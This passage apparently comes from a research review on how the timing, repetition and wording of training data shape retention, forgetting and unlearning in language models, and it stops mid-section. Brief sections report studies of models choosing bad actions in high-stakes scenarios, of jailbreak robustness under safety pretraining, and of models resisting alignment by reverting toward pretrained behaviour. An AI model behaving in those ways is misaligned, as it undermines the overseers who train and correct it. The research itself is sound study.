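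Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When a model was trained on only one biography of each person, a probe could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before it. The model seemed to have learned that someone with this birth date, university and degree worked at this company, without connecting the company to the person's name. When a model was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, the probe could identify nearly every detail as soon as the name appeared.

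The model saw these facts as early in training as possible, yet it still failed a basic test of integration on the ones with a single wording. If a model fine-tuned on fifty copies of a sentence about the Velmora lighthouse can only recite that sentence, the copying may be the cause, and the same fifty copies might have worked no better in pretraining.

A finished model may even have an advantage when it learns a fact from one wording, because it has already read about many people in many wordings and has usually practised answering questions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about the others. When they mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography each.

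Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the effect of wording on late knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on 862 facts about 100 invented people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. In sentences they hadn't seen, the models gave the missing word an average probability of 0.39 to 0.47 after training on one description, and 0.61 to 0.68 after training on three. Varied wording clearly helped, but models trained on one description could still use the facts to some extent.

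In 44 of 48 comparisons, which also included a model trained on TOFU authors, unlearning worked at least as well after training on three paraphrases, even though one might expect the better-learned facts to be harder to remove. Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent and a method called a task vector, which overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change.

Their main measure compares how quickly scores on the forget set and the retain set fall as unlearning gets stronger. They divide both scores by their starting values, plot the retain score against the forget score, and take the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the two scores fall at the same rate, and an area of 1 means the target knowledge disappears with no loss on the retain set. In half of the 48 comparisons they didn't divide by the starting values, which favours the model that recalls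 more to begin with. In the normalised comparisons alone, training on paraphrases did at least as well about four-fifths of the time.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krishnan and colleagues, who also presented frequent facts in more wordings but found that more of that knowledge remained after unlearning. In both experiments, more wordings also meant more repetitions, since Wu and colleagues made the same number of passes through three times as many texts. The difference may come from what they measured. Krishnan and colleagues applied unlearning to questions and tested what remained in biographies, while Wu and colleagues measured whether the targeted facts declined faster than the others. Unlearning can mostly affect the targeted facts and still leave them available in another format.

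On this evidence, varied wording is probably part of the reason early facts are better integrated, but it does not explain well why they are harder to suppress.

### Facts that share a passage

In ordinary text, a fact usually comes with others. A paragraph about Velmora might give the lighthouse's opening year, the engineer's name and the size of the harbour in a single sentence. Fine-tuning benchmarks more often teach each fact in its own question. Wu and colleagues tested whether this matters by teaching the invented people's details in summary paragraphs, with three versions of each. These are averages of their normalised measure over the three models and two unlearning methods, when the text used for unlearning differed from the training text:

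| How the model learned the facts | Selectivity of unlearning |
|---|---|
| One description of each fact | 0.63 |
| Three paraphrases of each fact | 0.64 |
| Summary paragraphs | 0.50 |
| Summary paragraphs, removing everything about a person | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs made of separate sentences | 0.61 |

After training on summary paragraphs, unlearning weakened the targeted facts and the rest at the same rate. Weaker learning can't explain this, because the models had learned the facts about as well as they did from single descriptions. Paraphrasing made almost no difference here, and most of its benefit came when the researchers used the training text itself for unlearning.

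Removing all the facts about 12 people, instead of facts scattered across many people, made unlearning more selective. Writing each paragraph as a list of separate sentences improved selectivity even more. The lack of selectivity therefore comes mainly from weaving facts together in the same prose, and less from putting them in the same passage.

All of these facts came from fine-tuning, yet some were much harder to remove cleanly than others, which is direct evidence that a model can hold late knowledge in an entangled form. Early facts may seem entangled partly because pretraining text is mostly continuous prose. Wu and colleagues did not test pretrained facts, so it is unclear how much of the usual gap between early and late facts this explains.

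### Facts that the model half knows

A new fact can also connect to something the model learned earlier, sometimes to a weak memory of the same fact. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before fine-tuning, the model's most likely answer was the right number for only 22 terms.

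The researchers also drew 50 random answers per term from the original model. If at least one was correct, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the number. During fine-tuning, the model learned these numbers after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. After 20 passes, it had learned 98% of the numbers it had latent knowledge of and 70% of the others. After statistical adjustment for how common the terms and numbers were, it learned numbers it had latent knowledge of at about 2.7 times the rate of the others.

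The number for ataxia could therefore look like late knowledge even if fine-tuning only strengthened an early memory. Sampling 50 answers will miss many such cases. If the model gives the right number 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 samples contain it.

Latent knowledge had no visible effect on whether the model retained what it knew, but the test was small. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed 43 gene-related terms that the model already knew before fine-tuning on similar terms. The model got 24 of them wrong at some point during the 20 passes of fine-tuning. Terms included in the fine-tuning data were about 90% less likely to be lost at any given time than terms left out. The estimate for latent knowledge was so uncertain that the true effect could be anything from strong protection to a several times higher risk of loss.

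The model also learned a few numbers that were not in the fine-tuning data. It initially got 379 of the omitted terms wrong but got 22 of these right at some point, mostly terms for which it had latent knowledge. This resembles the recovery of pretrained facts after unlearning.

### Longer training and grokking

Early facts have often had a long time to settle as well as more repetitions. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, tested whether much longer training makes knowledge harder to remove. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, until the networks grokked (suddenly generalised) long after they had begun to overfit the training images. They then tried to remove some images from two of the classes. These are the results for one network, a ResNet, when SCRUB had to remove 15% of the images in those classes:

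| Network | Images to keep | Images to forget | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking, original | 79.3% | 86.3% | 73.7% |
| Before grokking, after SCRUB | 78.5% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| After grokking, original | 100% | 100% | 80.7% |
| After grokking, after SCRUB | 89.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

SCRUB hardly changed the early network. In the grokked network, it lowered accuracy on the images to be forgotten by 20.5 points, to about the level for images the network had never seen, which is roughly what successful unlearning should do. Unlearning was more selective in the grokked network, but it still lowered accuracy on the images to be kept by 10.3 points.

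To explain the result, Liang and Li compared the weight updates for the two sets of images. Before grokking, the updates had a cosine similarity of 0.999, so removing one image would damage the others almost equally. After grokking, the similarity fell to 0.426. More training had made unlearning harder until grokking reversed the trend.

This is weak evidence about language models. Grokking in these networks took about 500,000 steps on a small dataset, whereas language models train on much of their text only once or a few times. Grokking also requires some pattern to generalise, and a model could not work out from its other knowledge that the Velmora light first shone in 1931.

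Liang and Li also tested a language model, Phi-1.5, but it didn't grok on TOFU as a whole. They instead compared questions whose loss had almost stopped falling by pass 20 of 100 with questions the model was still learning. After gradient ascent on 50 questions, a measure of how easily the answers could be extracted fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for the quickly learned questions, but only to 0.518 for the others. With RMU, the two groups ended up almost level, at 0.560 and 0.586. The quickly learned questions may simply have been easier, or closer to what Phi-1.5 already knew. Both groups were also learned during fine-tuning, so the experiment only compares knowledge learned earlier and later within that late stage of training.

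### A two-by-two design

To separate timing from exposure, an experiment needs early and late facts at both low and high levels of repetition and varied wording. Most of the published evidence fits into one of these combinations. For example, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces questions about real topics, such as the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, that are less connected in the training data than Harry Potter. These topics belong with the less repeated early facts, though another of them, the Challenger disaster, is well known.

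| | Few repetitions or one wording | Many repetitions and varied wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Learned early | Infrequent people in Krishnan and colleagues; single biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li; historical topics in *Unlearning That Lasts* | Frequent people in Krishnan and colleagues; reworded biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li; celebrities in Ma and colleagues, Kawakami and colleagues, and Chew and colleagues |
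| Learned late | Single descriptions in Wu and colleagues; invented people in Ma and colleagues, Kawakami and colleagues, and Chew and colleagues | Three paraphrases in Wu and colleagues; synthetic documents in Slocum and colleagues |

Krishnan and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li, and Wu and colleagues each compare facts that differ in exposure but not in timing. In the studies of celebrities and invented people, timing and exposure change together. A test of timing needs to compare early and late facts with the same exposure, and none of these studies does that. Experiments that keep the data fixed and vary when the model trains on it come closer.

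A full test could use 400 invented lighthouses with random opening years. The experimenter puts 200 into pretraining and 200 into fine-tuning. In each phase, 100 lighthouses each appear five times, always in the same sentence, and the other 100 each appear 500 times in different sentences. Every lighthouse has its own passages, so none is more connected than the rest. The experimenter then applies the same unlearning method to all of them and measures how much accuracy remains.

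These made-up results show why comparing opposite corners isn't enough:

| Accuracy remaining after unlearning | Exposure matters more | Timing matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Early, 500 sentences | 80% | 80% |
| Early, one sentence | 40% | 70% |
| Late, 500 sentences | 70% | 40% |
| Late, one sentence | 30% | 30% |

A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would find a 50-point gap in both columns, but timing accounts for 10 of those points in the first column and 40 in the second. The effects also might not simply add together. For example, timing could matter a great deal for facts the model saw five times and not at all for facts it saw 500 times.

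For a fair comparison, the experimenter would also have to give the model as much unrelated training after the late lighthouses as after the early ones, before unlearning starts. Choosing only facts that the model can still recall equally well would take less compute, but it would bring back the selection effect.

The facts in the lower row also need to be ones the model first learned late. Llama 3.1 8B already knew most of the fine-tuned facts in Borisiuk and colleagues' benchmark, so they belong in the upper row and can't show how late facts behave. Some of the catalogue numbers in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment have the same problem, even though the model got them wrong at first. Invented facts with random answers, like the birthdays Deeb and Roger used, avoid this problem.

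## Experiments that move the same data to a different time

Several research groups have run experiments similar to the test with 400 invented lighthouses, moving the same data to a different point in training. Mixing some of the data into pretraining often helps the model remember it longer, but a model can completely forget data that appears only at the start.

### Early data and data spread throughout

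Data that a model meets early may appear only at the start of pretraining or, like a famous date, keep recurring until the end.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) varied when models saw the same texts. It trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, into which it inserted book passages, biographies and questions from standard tests. Each inserted text appeared between 1 and 256 times, and together the insertions made up 0.08% of the tokens. One model received them throughout training. Six others received them only in the first half, the second half, or one of the four quarters.

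By the end of training, the model trained on the texts only in the first quarter no longer had them memorised. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models could forget the texts once they were no longer in the training data. The model trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than the one trained on them throughout.

Training on a text early therefore did not keep the model from forgetting it later, which agrees with the tests by Jagielski and colleagues, where models also forgot single examples over time. The last-quarter model benefited from having seen the texts more recently, and its repetitions were also closer together. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens when the copies are spread over the whole run, but about once every 98 million when they all fall in one quarter.

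Insertions were equally dense in the first and last quarters, but the first-quarter model then trained on 75 billion tokens of other text, while the last-quarter model had no further training. A fairer comparison could test both models 25 billion tokens after their last insertion, using the first-quarter model's checkpoint at 50 billion tokens and training the last-quarter model on 25 billion more. Wei and colleagues released their models and checkpoints, so this wouldn't require repeating the original runs.

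### Early exposure followed by unrelated fine-tuning

Feng and colleagues did measure what survives the next round of training, so their experiments are the most direct test of durability so far. They trained each model in three stages:

1. Pretraining on C4, a large collection of web text. Models with 135 million parameters trained on about 10 billion tokens, and models with 1 billion parameters trained on about 20 billion.
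2. A target phase on a smaller dataset. This was either MusicPile, a collection of text about music, or FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers.
3. Fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of something else, such as ChemPile, a collection of chemistry text.

The researchers also gave some models early exposure by mixing a fraction λ of the target (music) dataset into pretraining. At λ = 0, the model gets no early exposure, and at λ = 1, it makes one full pass through the dataset, with the music scattered among the web pages. The immediate loss is the model's loss on unseen music text right after the target phase. The retained loss is its loss on the same text after the chemistry training.

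In one experiment, the researchers repeated the music dataset in the target phase until the loss on unseen music stopped improving. They tried five values of λ from 0 to 1 and datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. The immediate loss barely changed with λ, but the retained loss consistently fell as λ rose. In a made-up example, two models might both have an immediate loss of 2.0 but losses of 2.6 and 2.3 after the chemistry training. Comparing their losses on music before that training would not reveal this difference.

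The full 300 million tokens of music used early in training made up only about 3% of pretraining, and the smallest dataset about 0.3%. But the models with early exposure may still have trained on more music in total, so this experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which they trained every model on each piece of music text exactly once. With the largest dataset and λ = 0.25, for example, they used 75 million tokens of music in pretraining and the other 225 million in the target phase. As λ rose and more of the music moved into pretraining, the immediate loss (before the chemistry training) got worse and the retained loss (after it) improved.

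A model that starts with a worse score has less performance to lose, which could narrow the gap between two models but couldn't reverse their order. The reversal is therefore good evidence that what a model learns from the same amount of training on music lasts longer when some of that training happens during pretraining. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division of the data lies between the two extremes, which makes sense for a developer who cares about both losses. But they report that retained loss improves consistently as λ rises, so a developer who cared only about retained loss would seem to do best by putting nearly all the data into pretraining.

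Moving the music also changed its share of the training text and the learning-rate schedule. Music made up at most about 3% of the text in pretraining but all of it in the target phase. And because the early music was mixed in throughout pretraining, the experiments don't test music that appears only at the start. A useful control would mix the same music into only the last tenth of pretraining. If the retained loss improved as much, the benefit would come from mixing the music with other text, not from starting early.

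The losses are also weak evidence about isolated facts, because they are computed on unseen text and mostly measure how well a model predicts writing about music in general.

### Other datasets and larger models

The result could also depend on the settings of the later phases. A higher learning rate in the final stage may teach the model more chemistry but destroy more of its knowledge of music. Feng and colleagues therefore trained models with many combinations of settings and plotted retained loss against chemistry loss. For each method, they kept only the models that no other model beat on both losses. These models form a frontier of the best trade-offs available with that method.

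In the 135-million-parameter models, early exposure improved the frontier in all four pipelines they tried:

- music, then chemistry
- music, then instructions
- instructions, then chemistry
- instructions, then music

It also helped the models keep their ability to predict ordinary web text. The benefit appeared whether the target phase trained all the weights or only LoRA corrections, although training all the weights generally gave a better trade-off.

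The results for the 1-billion-parameter models were less uniform. Early exposure to music helped again. Early exposure to FLAN did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining FLAN and learning the next task, but early exposure to Tulu 3, a newer and more varied set of instructions, did. In a check on the pipeline from music to instructions, the ranking of the methods was clear after 6% of the final fine-tuning and did not change afterward.

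The researchers also looked for the same pattern in a larger public model, OLMo 2 7B, whose pretraining they couldn't change. They trained the supervised fine-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of the earlier fine-tuning examples. They used the base model's loss on each example to estimate how familiar that example was before fine-tuning. The more familiar an example was, the less the model forgot it. Among examples that the fine-tuned model predicted about equally well, it forgot the familiar ones roughly a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

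This is close to comparing early and late knowledge in an ordinary model. If the fine-tuned model predicts two examples equally well, more of its score on the one that was unfamiliar to the base model comes from fine-tuning. The model's score on that example then fell further. But the examples weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and the familiar ones may contain more common phrases, which the chemistry text would reinforce. The pattern held within individual sources of examples, so differences between sources can't explain it.

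### Replay and dropout in the target phase

Developers can also change how the model learns the target data during the target phase. Feng and colleagues tried replay, mixing web text into the target phase at 1% of the training budget. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's activations (2% or 5% here) at each training step so that the model can't depend too heavily on any one.

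In the smaller models, replay and dropout both improved retention after the final fine-tuning, with or without early exposure, but worked best when combined with it. In the 1-billion-parameter models, dropout still helped, but replay on its own made little difference to the trade-off between retaining music and learning the next task, even at 10%. Replay did help these models keep their ability to predict web text, which dropout often damaged. Combining replay, dropout and early exposure gave the best trade-off.

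If early exposure works only because it mixes the music with web text, replaying web text in the target phase should provide some of the same benefit. Replay helped the smaller models but barely helped the larger ones, which still benefited from early exposure to music. This suggests that mixing isn't the whole explanation. The test is limited, though, because web text made up only 10% of the target phase, compared with at least 97% of the pretraining mix.

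### Small datasets and repeated passes

None of these models made more than one early pass through the target data. Feng and colleagues point to evidence that mixing such data into pretraining can also immediately improve target-domain performance, so a developer might want to repeat a scarce dataset many times.

Whether to include the target data from the start of pretraining depends on the size of the dataset. If the target data makes up 1% of a 200-billion-token pretraining run, the model trains on 2 billion tokens of it. That is about seven passes through a dataset of 300 million tokens, but nearly 700 through one of 3 million. With enough repetition, a model starts to memorise the training text, and its predictions on new text get worse. For a very small dataset, it may be better to add the data late in pretraining or keep it for fine-tuning.

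The right share also depends on the length of pretraining, because a share that gives the model a few useful passes over the data in a short run can give it far too many in a long one. Early exposure should matter less for data that resembles ordinary web text, since the model will have seen similar material in pretraining.

### When midtraining starts

Very few published experiments vary when specialised data enters training and then measure how much of what the model learned from it remains after a later phase. Midtraining seems a natural place to study this, because developers have to choose when it begins. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* examines whether the effects of midtraining last, but focuses on the training that follows it.

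Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, varied the starting time most systematically. They trained models on 128 billion tokens, mostly from C4, and then fine-tuned them. In models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, they introduced code after 12 billion to 105 billion tokens, making up 10% to 80% of the mix. An 80% share gave the best results on code when it started early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it started at 105 billion tokens.

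Raising the share of code did not make up for introducing it later. Results got worse as the researchers moved from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion. The later schedules contained more code in total (about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens, respectively), so a shortage of code can't explain the decline.

They also compared midtraining that mixed code with web text against continued pretraining on code alone. These are the losses of the 160-million-parameter model after fine-tuning on Python, along with the approximate amount of code each schedule contains:

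| Training before fine-tuning | Code tokens | Loss on Python | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | none added | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards | 23 billion | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% code from 83 billion tokens onwards | 45 billion | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The model that started code early did better on both measures, with about half as much code. But its code was mixed with web text and the late code wasn't, so the comparison changes both the timing and the mixture.

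Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on, so a large late change in the data does harm. The learning rate may contribute, since it has decayed to a small fraction of its peak by 105 billion tokens. However, a low learning rate doesn't obviously explain why 10% code did better than 80% at that point.

The researchers measured forgetting by the loss on web text after fine-tuning, which tests how well midtraining protects early knowledge. With 20% code, the 160-million-parameter model showed this protection only after about 20,000 training steps, later than it showed the improvement in Python. The researchers also fine-tuned code-trained models on science questions and general chat, but recorded only the loss on the new task and on web text. They did not test those models on code again, which would have measured how well the models retained the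 midtraining data.

### Safety data introduced at different times

The best time to introduce data can also depend on how people use the finished model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text.

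The safety data consisted of altered versions of harmful web pages. A language model rewrote some pages to explain why the content was dangerous, and turned the most harmful ones into requests with refusals. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to predict the tag when something harmful was coming.

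They generated answers in two ways. Ordinary top-k decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam develops ten possible answers at once and discards the half in which the model considers the warning tag most likely to come next. These are the starting points that gave the safest results:

| Test | Top-k decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
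| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Against automatically optimised jailbreaks | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The fine-tuning on mathematics comes closest to testing whether safety training survives, because it had nothing to do with safety. With top-k decoding, the models did best if they had first trained on safe text for a while. Sam and colleagues suggest that models may integrate safety data more deeply once they have learned the basics of language. SafeBeam relies on a strong link between harmful text and the warning tag, and starting safety training early gives the model longer to learn that link. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text more easily in models that had started early, especially when the data included the tags.

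An earlier start also means more safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains with it for all 600 billion tokens, one that starts at 20% for 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data didn't always make models safer, so amount can't be the only factor. That argument is fair for the top-k results, but where the earliest start was best, as in most of the SafeBeam tests, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and amount.

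These tests measure behaviour, and timing may affect a habit of refusing differently from a fact. The only test of factual recall was TriviaQA. Accuracy was 12.7% when the safety data entered at the start, 10.0% when it entered 20% of the way through training, 5.8% at 60%, and 6.0% when it never entered. Starting at 60% was no better than leaving the data out, even though the model trained with it for 240 billion tokens. But the safety data wasn't designed to teach trivia, and the models saw different amounts of it, so this is weak evidence about when to teach facts.

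### Late data that works as well as early data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found only a small benefit from starting early. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, then tested whether the models chose a good or a bad action in thousands of scenarios. They gave one model these documents throughout training, about 5.5 billion tokens in total. They gave another 500 million tokens of them only in midtraining, the last 9% of training, and a third the same 500 million tokens only in a short phase of continued pretraining at the end.

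Before fine-tuning, the documents changed the models' choices most when they came late. After all the models had gone through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, the model that had seen the documents throughout chose the bad action in 13.2% of cases, and the one that had seen them only at the very end chose it in 15.2%. The late documents therefore had nearly the same lasting effect with less than a tenth as many tokens.

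Documents about AI systems that behave badly had a more lasting effect when they came late in training. After fine-tuning, a model that had seen these documents throughout training chose fewer bad actions than a model that had never seen them, while a model that had seen them only late in training still chose more. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so a difference as small as two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Still, these results don't seem to support a general rule that late training has only a weak effect.

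*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports an experiment that placed abstract data called Stack before, during or after ordinary language pretraining. Models answered questions best when Stack came first. The gains were smaller when it came during language pretraining, and there was no average gain when it came afterwards, even with the best learning rate tested. Adding more phases of Stack at 25%, 50% and 75% of language pretraining had mixed effects.

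Here, data that appeared only at the start had a lasting benefit, whereas the Hubble model forgot texts it saw only in the first quarter of training. The difference may lie in what the models had to retain. Later web text does little to reinforce the details of an invented biography, but it could keep exercising a general skill that helps predict language.

### Model size

Most of these experiments use much smaller models and far less data than commercial training. Model size matters because a small model may have to reuse the same parts of the network for early and late data. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested this first in simple image classifiers. They started some networks on images with random labels and others on images with correct labels, then trained all of them mainly on correct labels. Starting on random labels permanently reduced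 accuracy in narrow networks but had almost no effect in sufficiently wide ones, where the units most active on the early data generally overlapped less with those most active on the later data.

They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, the data was English for some models and code, mathematics, German or Finnish for others. In the second half, it was mostly English for all of them. At every size, the models that hadn't started with English finished with a higher loss on English. This comparison favours the models that started with English, because they also trained on much more of it. Harwani and Zheng argue that the phases were long enough for the models to learn nearly all they could from them, which would reduce this advantage but might not remove it.

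Early exposure to English helped the models that had started with other data. The researchers replaced a random 30% of training updates with batches from a tenth of the English data, throughout both halves of training. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this lowered the final loss on English and the average loss across both kinds of data. In separate tests on text classification, smaller models needed more early exposure to get the same benefit. These experiments measure how well a model learns late data, but they don't include a further training phase to test how long the model retains it.

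Early exposure might therefore matter less in very large models, which have more room to learn new things without disturbing old ones. But the image experiments gave larger networks no more to learn than smaller ones. In the language experiments, larger models got more data, and the disadvantage of a late start remained.

Commercial models are large, but they also train on a lot of text. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on nearly 850 tokens per parameter, compared with about 74 for the 135-million-parameter models in the experiments by Feng and colleagues and about 20 for their 1-billion-parameter models. If the effect of timing depends on a model's size relative to the amount it has to learn, it could still be considerable in large models. The results from OLMo 2 7B are consistent with this, but nobody has confirmed it by moving the same facts to a different time in the training of a model that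 large.

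## Theories of why timing could matter

Feng and colleagues found that a model retains more of what it learned about music when pretraining included some of the music. They suggest that early exposure lets the model store the music in parts of the network that later training doesn't change. Another theory, elasticity, explains retention by the amount of data in each phase. Other researchers argue that long training makes a network less flexible or more fragile. Each theory explains some of the evidence and conflicts with some of it.

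### Feature formation in a linear network

The feature theory describes a network that only multiplies its input by two matrices of weights, one after the other. Each task requires the network to reproduce a certain matrix. That matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength (its singular value), and Feng and colleagues call these strengths features. Pretraining, the music phase and the final chemistry training are each a task of this kind. There are three types of feature:

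- An invariant feature has the same strength in every task. It stands for general language ability.
- An inconsistent feature is active in every task, but music needs it to be stronger than web text and chemistry do.
- A specialised feature is active only in music. Web text and chemistry provide no input along its direction.

Write w for the strength that the network has given a feature so far. In a two-layer network, w is the product of two weights. If those weights are equal, gradient descent changes w at the rate

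rate = 4w(c − vw)

Here v is the average square of the input along the feature's direction, and c is the average of that input times the correct output. When v is 1, c is the strength the task requires, and w stops changing when it reaches c.

This equation explains why the network learns strong features first. Training starts with w close to zero, where w grows exponentially at a rate of about 4c, so a feature with c at 100 grows fifty times as fast as one with c at 2. A feature at exactly zero stays there, however useful it would be, because the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are zero.

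Early exposure to music changes c, the average strength of a specialised feature across the pretraining data. If the feature has strength β in the music task and music makes up a share α of pretraining, then c is αβ, because web text adds nothing to the average. Even a small share of music can make c large enough if β is large.

Feng and colleagues prove three theorems about this network:

1. Only a network with early exposure learns the specialised features in pretraining.
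2. The music phase then uses those features to lower the music loss. Without early exposure they are still at zero, so the music phase can only change the inconsistent features.
3. Chemistry training raises the music loss at least as much in the network without early exposure as in the network with it.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one feature of each type, with these strengths:

| Feature | Web text | Music | Chemistry |
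|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inconsistent | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Specialised | inactive | 50 | inactive |

If 10% of pretraining is music, the specialised feature has an effective strength of 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the inconsistent feature has an effective strength of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. Without music, the specialised feature has a strength of 0 and the inconsistent feature has a strength of 2.

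Now suppose pretraining stops when the network has learned two features. Either way it learns the invariant feature first. With early exposure, it then learns the specialised feature, and without it, the inconsistent one. The music loss is the sum of the squared differences between the network's strengths and those that music needs:

| After | Inconsistent and specialised, no early exposure | Music loss | Inconsistent and specialised, early exposure | Music loss |
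|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 and 0 | 2,600 | 0 and 5 | 2,169 |
| Music phase | 12 and 0 | 2,500 | 0 and 50 | 144 |
| Chemistry | 2 and 0 | 2,600 | 0 and 50 | 144 |

(The 5 follows the first theorem. Longer pretraining would take the feature on towards 50, but the later rows would be the same.)

Training on chemistry returns the inconsistent feature to 2, so the network without early exposure loses everything it gained in the music phase. The network with early exposure keeps all its gains, because v and c are both zero for the specialised feature during chemistry training. It has the small disadvantage that its loss on web text and chemistry ends at 4 instead of 0, because it never learned the inconsistent feature.

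### How the feature theory fares

The example leaves out the paper's upper limit on β, because the paper's assumptions can't all hold together. The limit keeps β below half the gap between an inconsistent feature's strengths in music and in web text. But another assumption requires αβ to exceed that feature's average strength in the mix, which is possible only if β is greater than the feature's full strength in music. The third theorem doesn't need the upper limit as long as the music phase runs close enough to convergence.

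With a large β, the theory predicts the observed better retention, but it also predicts that a network without the specialised features will do clearly worse on music straight after the music phase, with a loss of 2,500 against 144 in the example. In the experiments, early exposure hardly changed this immediate loss when the music phase ran to convergence.

The third theorem also concerns only the rise in loss, and it depends on when pretraining stops. If pretraining continued until the network with early exposure had also learned the inconsistent feature, chemistry would raise the music loss by 100 in both cases. Early exposure would still give a much lower loss at the end, but it wouldn't reduce forgetting.

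The assumption that unlearned features start the music phase at exactly zero matters even more. Feng and colleagues make this assumption even though they start pretraining from weights that are tiny but not zero. If the specialised feature instead starts the music phase at one millionth, then according to the equation it reaches nearly its full strength of 50 before the inconsistent feature gets within 0.1 of its target of 12. A feature strong enough to benefit from a little early exposure is also strong enough to grow quickly later, unless it starts extremely close to zero.

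In real networks, unused directions seem hard but not impossible to recover. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 207 people and 207 small networks classified bugs as good or bad. Six of the eight bugs followed a rule based on one feature, such as the wings, and the other two were exceptions. A network that has learned the rule has little activity along the other features, so updates to them are weak. Yet when the exceptions became more common during training, 51% of the networks learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 41% when the proportions stayed constant. Shuttleworth and colleagues' work on LoRA also suggests that recovery is possible, since fine-tuning added strong directions unlike any in the pretrained weights.

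The theory also assumes that the final task never activates the specialised features. If chemistry text activates the specialised feature slightly, with v at 0.01, and the correct output there is zero, that feature drops from 50 to about 29 by the time the inconsistent feature has settled near 2. The music loss then rises by about 435 in the network with early exposure and by 100 in the network without it, the reverse of the third theorem's result. The final loss is still lower with early exposure, at about 579 against 2,600.

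Real text probably overlaps in this way. The *Hubble* model forgot passages it had seen only in the first quarter of training. It should have retained them if it had stored them in features that ordinary web text never used.

Finally, all three tasks share the same singular vectors, so each feature changes independently of the others. In a language model, the directions used for chemistry would overlap with those used for music, and a change to one could disturb several others. The linear network is best taken as a demonstration that early exposure can protect knowledge by changing where a model stores it, but it gives little reason to expect complete protection.

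### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats training as data compression, because a model with a lower loss can encode the data in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by fitting its largest dataset well.

Their main theorem covers a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (fine-tuning) and a very small later one, D₃. If D₁ is k times as large as D₂, then as D₃ grows,

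change in compression of D₂ ≈ k × change in compression of D₁

up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items have most of the weight. Olmo 3 7B's pretraining data is about 59 times as large as its midtraining data and 131 times as large as its supervised fine-tuning data. On this theory, further training should therefore disturb what it learned in those later phases roughly 59 and 131 times as much.

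Ji and colleagues use the word elasticity because the formula resembles springs connected end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least. They tested two consequences. One of them, resistance, is that a model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour more easily than away from it. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on a dataset in three equal parts, saved a checkpoint after each part, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later answers and later checkpoints on earlier answers.

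Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The largest gap was 0.2268 against 0.3229, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This result could arise without any pull towards pretraining, because the later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier one's state, and the two directions use different text, which may not be equally easy to predict.

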